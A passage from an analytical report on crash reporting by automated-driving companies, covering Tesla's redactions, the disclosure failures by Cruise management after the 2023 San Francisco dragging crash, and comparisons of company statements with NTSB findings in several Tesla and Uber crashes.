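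Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning implies that a company would disclose good news, so it is puzzling that Tesla redacted even the narratives in which somebody else hit its car. Tesla may have redacted every narrative because publishing only the favorable ones would have led readers to draw conclusions about the rest. With all of them redacted, readers could not tell one crash from another. Its lawyers may equally have found it simpler to withhold every narrative than to review each one. The published data fit both explanations.

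The reversal did not extend to driver assistance. In September 2026, *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Tesla had redacted 99.9% of its driver-assistance crash narratives in every year of the data. Tesla also withheld the software version and the design-domain field from virtually all of its reports. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted essentially none of their narratives. Tesla accounts for about 85% of the industry's driver-assistance reports, or nearly 4,000 crashes, so its redactions remove most of the crash descriptions from the public record.

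The public files show that Tesla claims confidentiality but not how it justifies the claim. The best argument for a company in its position is that a rival who could match each software version with its crashes might work out where the system was weak and how quickly it was improving. A detailed narrative might also reveal how the car detects objects. The legal standard for such claims is fairly lenient. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a 2019 case that NHTSA cites in the order, the Supreme Court held that a company need not prove substantial competitive harm to keep commercial information confidential under the Freedom of Information Act.

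This argument supports redacting some sentences, but it does not seem to support redacting nearly all of them, because a rival would learn little about the software from a statement that a car hit a stopped truck at night. Four large competitors evidently think they can publish their narratives, although they report far fewer crashes and so reveal less. The robotaxi narratives weaken the argument further, because they concern a newer product and Tesla no longer needs to keep them all secret.

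Outsiders can sometimes recover part of what a redaction hides. Lambert matches the fields that remain public, including the city, vehicle, speed and time, with fatal crashes that the local press covered as ordinary accidents. In October 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) linked a report to a crash in which a Tesla crossed a highway median and killed a man. The following month, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three further cases.

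Because of the 30-second window, a report that driver assistance was engaged does not show that it was steering when the car left its lane. The driver might have taken over ten seconds earlier. The narrative could settle the question, perhaps in Tesla's favour, but Tesla has redacted it.

### Why crash counts are not crash rates

Suppose that company A reports 1,000 crashes in a year and company B reports 50. If A's cars drove 2 billion miles with the system on and B's drove 20 million, A had 0.5 reported crashes per million miles, one-fifth of B's rate of 2.5, despite reporting 20 times as many crashes.

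The order does not require companies to report how many miles they drive or how many vehicles they have on the road, so nobody can calculate crash rates from NHTSA's data. Lambert, who is critical of Tesla's redactions, acknowledges that Tesla's drivers probably cover more miles with driver assistance than any other company's, so its larger number of crashes is not necessarily a problem.

Adding the miles would help but would not make the comparison fair. If company B's poor telemetry misses half of its crashes, its true rate is 5 per million miles. Driver assistance is also often used on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile than on city streets. An automated system confined to one city faces different hazards from one used across the country.

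In its May 2026 notice, NHTSA replied that the order is "an early-warning mechanism" and not a programme for comparing companies on equal terms. It said that requiring mileage would change the order's focus and add to the burden on companies, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argued that the data have limited value because they lack mileage. Yet its recommended changes did not include mileage reporting and mostly called for fewer reports. It wanted to end reporting on driver assistance because such features are now common and companies must review every crash they hear about to decide whether it qualifies. By contrast, Consumer Reports, in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, called mandatory incident reporting essential to NHTSA's safety work.

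NHTSA's record supports its claim that the reports work as warnings. Reports under the order prompted the investigation described in NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which covered about 2.4 million vehicles. It examined whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, a driver-assistance product despite its name, could detect when glare or fog had impaired its vision and warn the driver. When NHTSA later opened an inquiry into possible traffic violations by the same system, it cited 62 complaints, four media reports and 14 reports under the order. Fewer than a fifth of these came from the order, which is unsurprising because running a red light without hitting anything doesn't trigger a report.

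Mileage matters less for an early warning than for a comparison, because a few similar crashes can justify an investigation whatever the crash rate. Prompt reporting matters more. A report that arrives several months late is of little use as a warning, so Tesla's delays defeated the purpose NHTSA gives for the order. The federal data also omit mileage, which leaves the companies in control of those figures. A developer can publish a crash rate based on its own mileage, and readers cannot check it against the federal data.

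### What a late report can cost

The October 2025 letter gives maximum civil penalties of $27,874 per violation per day, with a cap of $139,356,994 for a related series of daily violations. A single violation lasting 90 days could therefore cost up to

90 × $27,874 = $2,508,660,

or about $2.5 million. One violation on its own would take almost 14 years to reach the cap.

In the letter, these sums apply if the company fails to answer NHTSA's questions completely, accurately and on time, not to the 123 late crash reports. The order sets the same sums for failing to respond to it "timely, fully, or truthfully", which covers crash reports that are late, incomplete or false. Neither document sets them as a penalty for the crash or for a defect in the car.

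If NHTSA treated each of the 123 reports as a separate violation and all were equally late, the total penalty would reach the cap in 41 days. This is a hypothetical maximum. The agency would have to establish when Tesla had notice of each crash, which is why it asked for those dates, and it could settle for much less.

In the disclosure model, a company weighs the penalty against the cost of telling the truth. For a fleet of 2.6 million vehicles, a fine of $2.5 million comes to less than a dollar per vehicle, and the full cap comes to about $54. An over-the-air software update may cost less than that, but a recall that required new hardware could cost far more. The company also weighs the chance of a penalty. NHTSA has used its powers under the order against Cruise, for incomplete reports of a crash in October 2023, but a company deciding today whether to report a doubtful crash can also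 see that the audit of Tesla has gone more than a year without a published result.

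## What Cruise left out after the San Francisco crash of October 2023

NHTSA's case against Cruise began with a crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. Cruise's internal messages about the crash later became public, so outsiders can follow, almost hour by hour, what the company knew and what it told people. Most of the messages appear in a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel (Cruise, 2024). Cruise commissioned the review and filed it with the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the two state agencies that license robotaxis. Cruise also hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to explain what the car did, and a redacted version of Exponent's analysis is the review's appendix.

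### What the car did

At about 9:29 p.m., a woman crossing against a red light stopped in the left-hand lane of Fifth Street. A human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her into the right-hand lane, in front of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The Nissan's driver fled.

According to Exponent, the robotaxi began to brake a quarter of a second before it hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph. It would have had to start braking about half a second earlier to miss her. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It did not calculate how much less severe the impact would have been if the car had braked a little sooner.

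The robotaxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and moved off again about a twentieth of a second later. The collision-detection software had lost track of the woman's position and placed her beside the car, so it registered a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but the car was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact. It was already in that lane, but a map error kept the software from recognizing this.

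The car drove on for about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, with the woman underneath, and never recognised that she was there. It stopped because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a fault. Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact of some sort and would not have driven on without investigating.

Cruise therefore had a good case that the Nissan's driver was mainly to blame for the collision, as the police also concluded, but not that the driver was mainly to blame for the dragging.

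### What Cruise knew and what it said

The times below are on October 3 unless otherwise stated. The DMV is California's Department of Motor Vehicles, the other agency that licenses robotaxis.

| Time | What Cruise knew | What Cruise said |
|---|---|---|
| October 2, soon after 9:30 p.m. | A 14-second video shows the Nissan hitting the woman. It ends before the dragging. | Nothing yet |
| 12:53 a.m. | A contractor has photographed a trail of blood at the scene, but Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that other employees knew of the dragging. | A press statement describes the Nissan's role and does not mention the dragging. |
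| 3:45 a.m. | Matt Wood, director of systems integrity, tells a channel of 77 employees that the car drove on for one or two car lengths. He believes the woman was underneath. | No change to the statement |
| 6:00 to 7:30 a.m. | More than 100 people join a crisis meeting that discusses the dragging. The full 45-second video arrives at 6:28, and senior leaders meet at 6:45. | The leaders decide not to correct the statement. |
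| 10:05 a.m. to noon | Staff preparing to brief NHTSA have called the movement the "biggest issue". | Cruise briefs the mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV. The video freezes or cuts out, and nobody mentions the dragging. |
| 1:40 to 2:37 p.m. | Engineers have shown the leaders a chart of the car's movements. | Cruise sends NHTSA the full video, then files a one-day report that omits the dragging. |
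| 3:30 p.m. | As above | City officials see the whole video and ask about the movement. Cruise confirms it. |
| October 11 | *Forbes* has reported the dragging five days earlier. | The ten-day report gives "no updates". |
| October 24 | The DMV has just suspended Cruise's permits. | A blog post says the car pulled the woman forward about 20 feet. |
| November 3 | As above | The 30-day report includes the dragging. |

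Cruise could have learned what happened sooner. The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system notified nobody about it until it had processed all the other data from the car, more than four hours later. The contractor's photographs were in a company database by 2:23. Cruise also did not promptly question the remote-assistance staff who had been connected to the car. When a colleague interviewed them more than a week later, one recalled that "you could see and hear the bumps", and another that the car was already pulling over.

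### Why Cruise kept talking about the other driver

Cruise had reason to complain about the early coverage. News stories and a fire department statement said that its car had hit the woman but left out the Nissan. Cruise had video showing the Nissan's involvement within minutes. One executive wrote that the company was "under siege" and "drowning". Over 200 employees passed through an online "war room" meant to establish how the crash had happened, but they soon focused almost entirely on correcting the press.

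Staff chose clips that pointed to the human driver's fault. Just after 1 a.m., Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, cut a four-second clip that showed only the Nissan hitting the woman. Colleagues recalled that he wanted to avoid showing her injuries. The head of government affairs wanted regulators to see this clip first, to "establish clear fault of human driver". Wood made a 12-second clip that ended before the robotaxi reached her. Two other members of the government affairs team argued for showing regulators the most complete video available. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that regulators saw the short clips. Reporters saw a slowed-down, 21-second version that left out the dragging.

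As far as the review could establish, the people who chose these clips did not yet know about the dragging. They picked footage that supported an accurate point. The problem arose after 3:45 a.m., when Cruise knew about the dragging but did not change its account.

At their 6:45 meeting, the senior leaders discussed changing the press statement. One participant recalled that they left it alone because "we would lose credibility by editing a previously agreed upon statement". The head of communications did not want to prompt another round of news stories, and later wrote that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". An employee summarised the leaders' position in a message as "leaning towards not sharing unless we're backed into a corner".

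Well into the afternoon, communications staff were still telling reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". Outlets including CNBC and ABC News published versions of this statement. The car had stopped for only a twentieth of a second before moving again. Staff had drafted the sentence in good faith just after midnight, but senior communications staff knew by breakfast that it was wrong. Cruise did not delete it from its talking points until October 13, when a lawyer objected.

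When the chief operating officer told Vogt at 6:25 a.m. that the car had moved again, Vogt looked for a favourable comparison. He suggested simulating what a Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's place, which he thought "might be quite powerful". The chief operating officer suspected that a Cruise car would never have hit the woman. He may have been right, but the simulation could not have explained why a Cruise car had dragged her.

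### Briefings that relied on a video

Cruise planned its briefings around the full video. Employees told the reviewers that "the video speaks for itself". Wood would describe the crash, play the recording from his home computer and wait for questions.

The team that briefed NHTSA had thought about the dragging beforehand. At a preparatory meeting, the deputy general counsel said Cruise would need to explain why the car had moved, and Wood prepared an answer. NHTSA had also asked by email whether the car or the remote staff could tell that somebody was trapped underneath. But during the briefing the video kept freezing or going blank, and two participants recalled that Wood paused it after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. Nobody at NHTSA asked why the car had moved, and the team later marked that item "Not discussed" in its notes.

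The meeting may have given NHTSA a false impression as well as an incomplete one. Either Wood or an official said that nobody would want to move a car while a pedestrian was trapped under it, and the other agreed. They were probably talking about keeping the car still while firefighters freed her. An official who had not seen the end of the video could easily have concluded that the car had never moved with her under it. NHTSA received the full video less than three hours later, which limited the damage.

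The DMV had to wait ten days for its copy. It says that the footage it saw on October 3 ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees present recalled playing the full video, with interruptions, but one agreed with the DMV. Cruise's security staff examined Wood's computer and could not determine which version was shown. Nobody told the DMV about the dragging, whichever version it saw.

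Some employees noticed that the DMV had not picked up on the car's movement after the impact, but nobody called the DMV back to explain. Soon after the DMV briefing, the deputy general counsel wrote to a colleague that her bigger concern was that "no regulator has really clued in that we moved". Two interviewees had heard that another participant was relieved the DMV had not asked about it, and one of them recalled the phrase "we dodged a bullet".

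At 3:30 that afternoon, Wood played the same video to the city's transport agency, police and fire department, and this time the connection worked. Cruise again did not mention the dragging. The officials saw the car move with the woman underneath, asked about it and had the video replayed as many as six times. Two of the four Cruise employees present had never seen it before, and one compared the moment the car set off again to a "jolt of lightning".

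People who watched the recording to the end could see the dragging, but telling them about it would have been more reliable. The mayor's transport adviser reportedly noticed the car move again and asked nothing about it, and Cruise employees recalled DMV officials with their heads in their hands after the first impact. A company that waits for questions is relying on shocked viewers to spot the most important fact in 45 seconds of footage spread over nine camera views.

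### Three reports to NHTSA

At the time, NHTSA's reporting order required a report within one day of notice and an update on the tenth day. Cruise gave the job to a paralegal, who told the reviewers that he did not know about the dragging when he drafted the first report. The form called for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". He wrote that the robotaxi braked hard and made contact with the woman, that the Nissan left, and that the emergency services arrived, but did not mention the dragging.

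Colleagues edited the draft report, changing the Nissan "launching" the woman to "deflecting" her and removing a line that said the robotaxi was undamaged. Nobody discussed adding that the robotaxi had dragged her, though the report needed approval from the deputy general counsel, who had discussed the dragging that morning.

Some employees later argued that the narrative only had to describe the collision, which Quinn Emanuel found hard to reconcile with the words "post-crash details". A draft answer for a staff meeting added that NHTSA had already seen the full video, but this was wrong about the briefing, where the video had failed. Sending the video separately would not have helped anyone who relied on the published report.

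The paralegal filed the ten-day report without anyone telling him what to add. He had asked colleagues for "any updates to this incident" and for the woman's condition. An employee who dealt with the police replied "Unfortunately no", meaning only that he had no news of her condition. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions, found nothing new in the incident database and repeated the original narrative. No lawyer appears to have checked the report. By then the dragging was public, because a San Francisco politician had told *Forbes* about it. Cruise had declined to comment on that story to avoid prompting more coverage.

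More than 100 Cruise employees knew before the first briefing that the car had dragged the pedestrian, but the man who wrote the reports apparently did not. A large organisation can withhold a fact this way without anyone ordering it. That does not excuse the lawyers, who knew what had happened and left writing the reports to him.

The 30-day report finally included the dragging, a month after the crash. By then the DMV had suspended Cruise's permits and NHTSA had opened a defect investigation. General Motors (GM), which owned about 79% of Cruise's parent company, had urged Cruise to include the dragging, and the chief legal officer had told staff to be "complete and accurate". One of Cruise's lawyers thought including it was unnecessary because a forthcoming recall notice would contain the same information. In the report, Cruise wrote that the car had attempted to pull over, "pulling the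 individual forward".

### The sanctions

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, citing the car's behavior and Cruise's failure to disclose the movement. The DMV said this failure had hindered its ability to judge whether the cars were safe. It had learned of the movement from another government agency.

Cruise told NHTSA on October 27 that it was pausing driverless service everywhere, and on November 2 it filed a recall of 950 vehicles. The company said its new software would have kept the car stationary after the collision. On October 3, its engineers and safety staff had presented their findings to the company's leaders and raised the question of grounding the fleet. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". The fleet kept running for another three weeks, and for part of that time the DMV did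 not know that Cruise had left anything out.

On December 1, the utilities commission ordered Cruise to show why it should not be penalised for giving incomplete information and making misleading public comments. Cruise had told the public on October 24 that it had "proactively shared information" with regulators, including the full video. The commission had received the video only on October 19, in response to its own request. In the accompanying written response, Cruise mentioned that the car had pulled over but not that it had dragged someone. Cruise offered $75,000 in January 2024 and eventually settled for $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

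NHTSA's *Consent Order*, signed on September 26, 2024, imposed a $1.5 million penalty for the one-day and ten-day reports. NHTSA asserted there that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed them. Cruise also reviewed its earlier reports and amended four, all about low-speed crashes, to add details about the system's role, so the October reports were not the only ones that had left something out. For at least two years, Cruise had to give NHTSA regular reports on its operations, including the miles its cars drove in each zip code, a figure that the ordinary reporting rules do not require.

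The criminal case followed on November 14. Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors deferred the case for three years on condition that the company cooperated, set up a safety compliance programme and reported on it annually.

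GM had received much harsher terms in an earlier case, after it admitted failing to disclose a deadly defect in its cars. It forfeited $900 million and accepted an independent monitor of its safety reporting and public statements, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*. Prosecutors' announcement of the Cruise agreement mentions no monitor, so Cruise would again have written the account of its own conduct.

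The three payments totaled $2,112,500, or about $2,200 for each recalled vehicle. They are the penalty F in the disclosure model, and they were probably small compared with the loss of Cruise's California business. It is uncertain how much of that loss the omissions caused, because the DMV also objected to how the car had behaved and might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had been candid. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the defect investigation in January 2025, records that Cruise had ceased business operations and had no automated cars left on public roads.

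### What the law firm's review could establish

Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. It blamed "poor leadership" and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and said nobody had taken charge of telling regulators the facts. It also quoted messages that embarrassed Cruise, its client. Prosecutors later counted the thorough investigation, and Cruise's decision to publish the findings, in the company's favour.

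On the most serious question, the firm concluded that the evidence it had reviewed so far did not establish that employees had intended to mislead regulators. Its best argument was that Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video and shown it to three city agencies on the same day. A company planning to hide the dragging from the DMV would be unlikely to reveal it to other agencies that might tell the DMV.

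That is good evidence against a plan to conceal the dragging from every regulator. It is weaker evidence of what employees did once they realised that the DMV had not noticed. The firm acknowledged that two senior employees seemed relieved, but wrote that this did not show an intent to deceive "in the first instance". That may be right, but an employee who intended to reveal something at the start of a meeting can still be content afterwards not to have revealed it.

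Cruise said in its announcement of the results that the finding on intent applied to "its oral briefings on October 3". The press made the finding sound stronger, as in the SiliconANGLE headline *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident* (2024). Failing to establish intent is weaker than finding that there was none. Less than ten months later, Cruise admitted intent in a criminal case.

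The two conclusions are partly compatible. The criminal charge concerned the written report, and prosecutors accepted that staff had tried to show NHTSA the whole video and that technical problems had stopped them. But Quinn Emanuel had attributed the omissions in the written reports to misunderstanding and poor supervision, which is hard to reconcile with Cruise's admission. Cruise made the admission in a negotiated agreement that spared it a trial, and the announcement does not identify which employee had the intent. Even so, the admission deserves more weight on the written report than the law firm's doubts, because it went against the company's interest.

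On October 24, Cruise's chief legal officer, who had a stake in the result because he had attended the DMV briefing, proposed hiring an outside firm to review what happened. Otherwise, he wrote, there was "no basis for people to believe us". The head of government affairs agreed and wrote that Cruise could prove the DMV wrong. Cruise retained Quinn Emanuel the next day. The firm did not simply take Cruise's side, but Cruise wanted the review partly to win an argument with the DMV.

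Because the review was internal, the firm did not interview any of the officials who said that Cruise had misled them. This matters most where memories conflict. A Cruise employee said that on an October 3 call he had offered to show the utilities commission's analyst the full video, and the analyst swore that the employee had made no such offer. The firm, which had questioned only the employee, noted that some of Cruise's internal messages, written one and three weeks later, supported his account.

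The review also missed interviews with several witnesses. Cruise cut 24% of its staff on December 14, while the review was under way, and the firm learned only afterward about the two remote-assistance operators who had noticed the car's movement. One declined an interview and the other did not reply. The firm also did not interview four contractors who had been at the scene. In a reconstruction of the crash, Fortune (2024) noted that the investigation could not establish exactly what the remote-assistance team had seen. The firm did not consider the missing interviews essential, but these people were among those who could have said how early Cruise knew.

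GM, Cruise's owner, was also a client of the law firm that wrote the review. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the review quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover GM's. The review presents GM favorably, as having pressed Cruise to include the dragging in the 30-day report. GM may have deserved the credit, but readers have to rely on the account of a firm GM was paying, and they are not shown what GM's executives knew during the month before.

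Exponent's analysis has a similar weakness. Exponent relied on data and documents from Cruise and could not guarantee that they were accurate or complete. Its main findings were unfavourable enough to be believable, and they matched Cruise's own analysis. But Cruise treated most of the detail about how the software detected and classified the collision as confidential business information and blacked it out. Exponent found that the car mistook a frontal impact for a side impact, but outsiders cannot check this explanation against the data.

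## How companies and the NTSB explained the same crashes

Cruise's first account failed because it left out something the car had done. A company can also describe a crash accurately but explain it badly, most often by blaming the driver and not looking for other causes.

Blaming a driver means identifying a duty that the driver broke. Explaining the crash in terms of the whole system requires an account of all the conditions that produced it, including whatever made the driver's lapse likely and whatever turned the lapse into a collision. Both can be right about the same crash. If a car steers itself into a wall while the driver looks at a phone, both the steering and the driver's inattention were necessary for the crash.

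### Tesla in Williston, Florida, 2016

On May 7, 2016, a truck turned left across a divided highway near Williston, in front of a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver, Joshua Brown. He had been using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system.

Tesla published its account on June 30, two days after NHTSA began a defect investigation. It wrote that neither Autopilot nor Brown had noticed "the white side of the tractor-trailer" against a bright sky, as Heavy Duty Trucking reported. In the same post, quoted by Traffic Technology Today, Tesla called this the first known death in just over 130 million miles of driving with Autopilot on, and said that all American vehicles averaged one death every 94 million miles. One death is far too few for that comparison, because a standard 95% confidence interval for the true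 rate runs from about one death per 23 million miles to one per 5 billion.

Tesla's main sentence was accurate. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reports no sign that the car had detected the truck, and neither Brown nor the car braked. But it also reports that the system "was not designed to" identify a truck crossing its path. Tesla's mention of white paint and a bright sky suggests that an unlucky combination hid the trailer. But a witness said that sun glare was not a problem, and when NHTSA tested a Tesla and a Mercedes on a track, neither responded effectively to vehicles crossing ahead. Autopilot might well have missed a dark trailer on a cloudy day too. None of the companies NHTSA asked had designed its automatic braking for crossing traffic in cars up to the 2016 model year.

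Tesla's sentence also omits how Brown had been driving before the truck appeared. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of his 41-minute trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds, about 1% of that time. At his speed, the system could wait one to five minutes before displaying a message telling him to hold the wheel. If he ignored the message, it sounded a chime. A touch on the wheel restarted the sequence. Brown got seven messages and six chimes, but he never let the warnings reach the second, louder chime.

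The monitoring therefore worked as Tesla had designed it, even though Brown barely touched the wheel. The NTSB considered contact with the wheel a poor measure of attention, because a driver can hold it without looking at the road. It inferred that Brown was inattentive mainly from the crash itself, in which he had up to 10.4 seconds to see the truck and did nothing. Investigators could not determine what had distracted him.

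The other design question was where Autopilot would operate. Tesla's manual described Autopilot's steering function as intended for highways and limited-access roads, which drivers enter and leave by ramps. The road where Brown died had ordinary junctions, but Autopilot still worked there. The software already classified roads by type and used the type to limit cruising speed, allowing up to 90 mph on this one. Tesla could have used the same information to make Autopilot unavailable on unsuitable roads. Board member Christopher Hart wrote in a concurring statement that the manual's warning was ambiguous because the road was "arguably a highway", and that very few owners read the manual anyway.

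The NTSB adopted its finding of probable cause on September 12, 2017, sixteen months after the crash. It cited the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Brown's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It found that Autopilot's design had contributed to that overreliance by letting him disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways contrary to Tesla's guidance. The NTSB explained why Brown had not been watching, whereas Tesla's account went no further than his failure to notice the truck.

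Tesla had already updated its cars in September 2016 to shorten the time drivers could keep their hands off the wheel and to disable Autopilot's steering function after three warnings. Drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

### Tesla in Mountain View, California, 2018

Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer, died on March 23, 2018, when his Tesla Model X, with Autopilot steering, left its lane on a highway in Mountain View and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph.

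Tesla issued its first statement on March 27, before it had recovered the car's logs. It attributed the severity of the crash to a damaged crash attenuator, the device that should have cushioned the barrier, according to Fortune's *The Tesla Autopilot Crash Investigation* (2018). The Drive reported that Tesla also said drivers had used Autopilot on that stretch of road roughly 85,000 times. On March 30, after recovering the logs, Tesla confirmed that Autopilot had been on. Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot was activated during fatal crash under investigation* reproduces Tesla's March 30 post in full.

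Tesla issued a third statement on April 10, after Huang's family had hired a law firm. Korosec (2018) printed it in full in *Tesla Blames Driver in Latest Fatal Model X Crash*. The statement led to Tesla's exit from the NTSB's investigation, to which it had been a party.

The NTSB published its preliminary data on June 7, 2018, and Electrek's *NTSB releases preliminary report on fatal Tesla crash on Autopilot* (2018) includes them. The NTSB announced the probable cause on February 25, 2020, and states it in *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*.

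| Tesla's statements | The NTSB's findings |
|---|---|
| The driver received several visual warnings and one audible one "earlier in the drive" (March 30). | During the last continuous use of Autopilot, he received two visual warnings and one audible one, all more than 15 minutes before the crash. |
| The car did not detect his hands on the wheel for the last six seconds (March 30). | This was correct. The car had detected them for 34 of the last 60 seconds. |
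| He had about five seconds and 150 metres of clear view, and took no action (March 30). | Nobody braked or steered away. The car began steering left seven seconds before impact and sped up from 62 to 70.8 mph in the last three. |
| The damaged attenuator made the crash so severe (March 27 and 30). | The NTSB agreed, and faulted the California Highway Patrol and the state's transport department for leaving it unrepaired. |
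| Inattention was "the only way for this accident to have occurred" (April 10). | The probable cause begins with Autopilot steering the car out of its lane. The driver's distraction and overreliance come next. |

Each of Tesla's factual statements about the driver is defensible, but the company left out what the car did. Tesla reported in its March 30 post that Huang did nothing for five seconds, but did not mention that Autopilot had begun steering towards the barrier two seconds before that. Electrek immediately wrote that it was still unclear how the car had moved from its lane to the barrier. The NTSB later took the steering and speed figures from data recorded by the car, so Tesla could probably have given some of them in March.

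Huang had set the cruise control to 75 mph, but the car had been travelling more slowly behind another vehicle. Four seconds before the crash it was no longer following anything, so it accelerated towards the set speed, as Fortune's *Tesla Model X in California Crash Sped Up Seconds Before Impact* (2018) explains. The speed control worked normally, but the steering had already taken the car to the wrong place.

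The timing of the warnings caused the most confusion. Tesla's phrase "earlier in the drive" was true, but it could mean ten seconds or half an hour. The Mountain View Voice (2018) told local readers that Huang had received the warnings as he approached the barrier, and the car site autoevolution said he ignored them "in the seconds before the crash". Both were wrong, because the warnings came more than 15 minutes before the crash, enough time for a car to cover about 16 miles at 65 mph. When the preliminary data came out, Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin remarked in its Radionavigation Laboratory's *Tesla Autopilot System Warned Driver to Put Hands on Wheel* that the car had been silent as it drove into the barrier.

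Tesla was nevertheless right that Huang had not been paying attention, and the NTSB's findings about him were in some ways harsher than Tesla's. The NTSB concluded that a game on his phone had probably distracted him. He had also let Autopilot steer past the barrier even though his car had veered towards it before (Beene and Levin, 2020, *Tesla autopilot coupled with cell phone distraction caused fatal crash, says NTSB*).

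Tesla cited that history against Huang in April, saying he had told his family Autopilot was unreliable at that spot. The history does count against him, but it also means the steering error was repeatable, which is hard to reconcile with the reassurance about 85,000 uses. An owner who knows of such a fault can avoid that stretch of road, but only Tesla can correct the software in every car.

The NTSB named the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor. The car detected Huang's hands on the wheel for 34 seconds of his last minute, when he was probably playing a game, so detecting hands was a poor test of whether he was paying attention. On an earnings call that May, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that serious crashes usually involved experienced users who had become complacent. The NTSB also blamed complacency but, unlike Tesla, thought the manufacturer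 should design against it.

Tesla's strongest argument was that if other drivers wrongly came to think Autopilot was unsafe, they would stop using it and more of them would die. That would be a serious harm if Autopilot does save lives, but the figures in Tesla's March 30 post did not establish that it does. Tesla compared one death per 86 million miles in all American vehicles with one per 320 million miles in Teslas "equipped with Autopilot hardware". The second figure includes every mile driven in those cars with Autopilot off, so it is weak evidence of Autopilot's safety. In 2016, Tesla had at least counted only miles driven with Autopilot on.

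### Tesla in Culver City and Delray Beach

In January 2018, a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire truck parked on a freeway in Culver City, near Los Angeles. The NTSB again cited both the driver's inattention and a design that let him disengage from driving. It reviewed this crash alongside the one in Mountain View to look for common problems. In its summary of these investigations, the NTSB wrote that the predominant method of monitoring drivers, checking their grip on the wheel, was inadequate.

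The 2019 crash in Delray Beach, Florida, closely resembled the one in Williston. A truck pulled across the path of a Tesla on Autopilot, this time a Model 3, and the car went under the trailer and lost its roof. The driver died. Engadget's *NTSB criticizes Tesla Autopilot design in Model 3 crash report* says that about 34 junctions and private driveways opened onto the five-mile stretch of highway where the crash happened. Tesla's analysis found that Autopilot had not treated the truck as a threat, because Tesla had designed it for roads without crossing traffic.

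The NTSB's probable cause for the Delray Beach crash, like the one for Williston, begins with the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention. This time the NTSB added that Tesla had not restricted Autopilot to "the conditions for which it was designed". The NTSB had recommended such a limit to Tesla and five other manufacturers in 2017. In 2020 its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, complained that 881 days had passed and that Tesla alone had not replied. Nobody can be sure that a limit would have saved the driver, since he might have been inattentive without Autopilot. But a limit based on the type of road would have made Autopilot unavailable there, whereas Brown's failure to notice a truck gave Tesla nothing to change.

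### Uber in Tempe, Arizona, 2018

The local police chief was the first to clear Uber after its fatal crash in Tempe. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own prototype automated driving system, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it.

The next day, the chief, Sylvia Moir, told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that "it would have been difficult to avoid this collision" whether a person or a computer was driving, because Herzberg had come out of the shadows. *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault for Its Self-Driving Car* (Jenkins, 2018) brought the story to a national audience. According to The Drive's *Uber May Not Be at Fault in Fatal Self-Driving Car Accident*, Moir had watched video from the car that the public had not yet seen, and she repeated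 the operator's description of the crash as "like a flash". Phoenix New Times later pointed out that her department had only just begun its investigation when she spoke.

The police released the footage two days after she spoke. Herzberg appears out of the darkness only a moment before the impact, which seemed to support Moir. But a dashcam recording is a poor guide to what a person could have seen, and five of the six streetlights near the site were working. The car did not depend on that camera either, because it also had radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light and works in the dark. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. Moir had no obvious reason to favour Uber, but she had relied on images from Uber's car and its operator's account, both of which left out what the car's other sensors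 had recorded.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes those recordings in detail. The table covers them up to the moment of impact.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | How the system classified Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Stationary |
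| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
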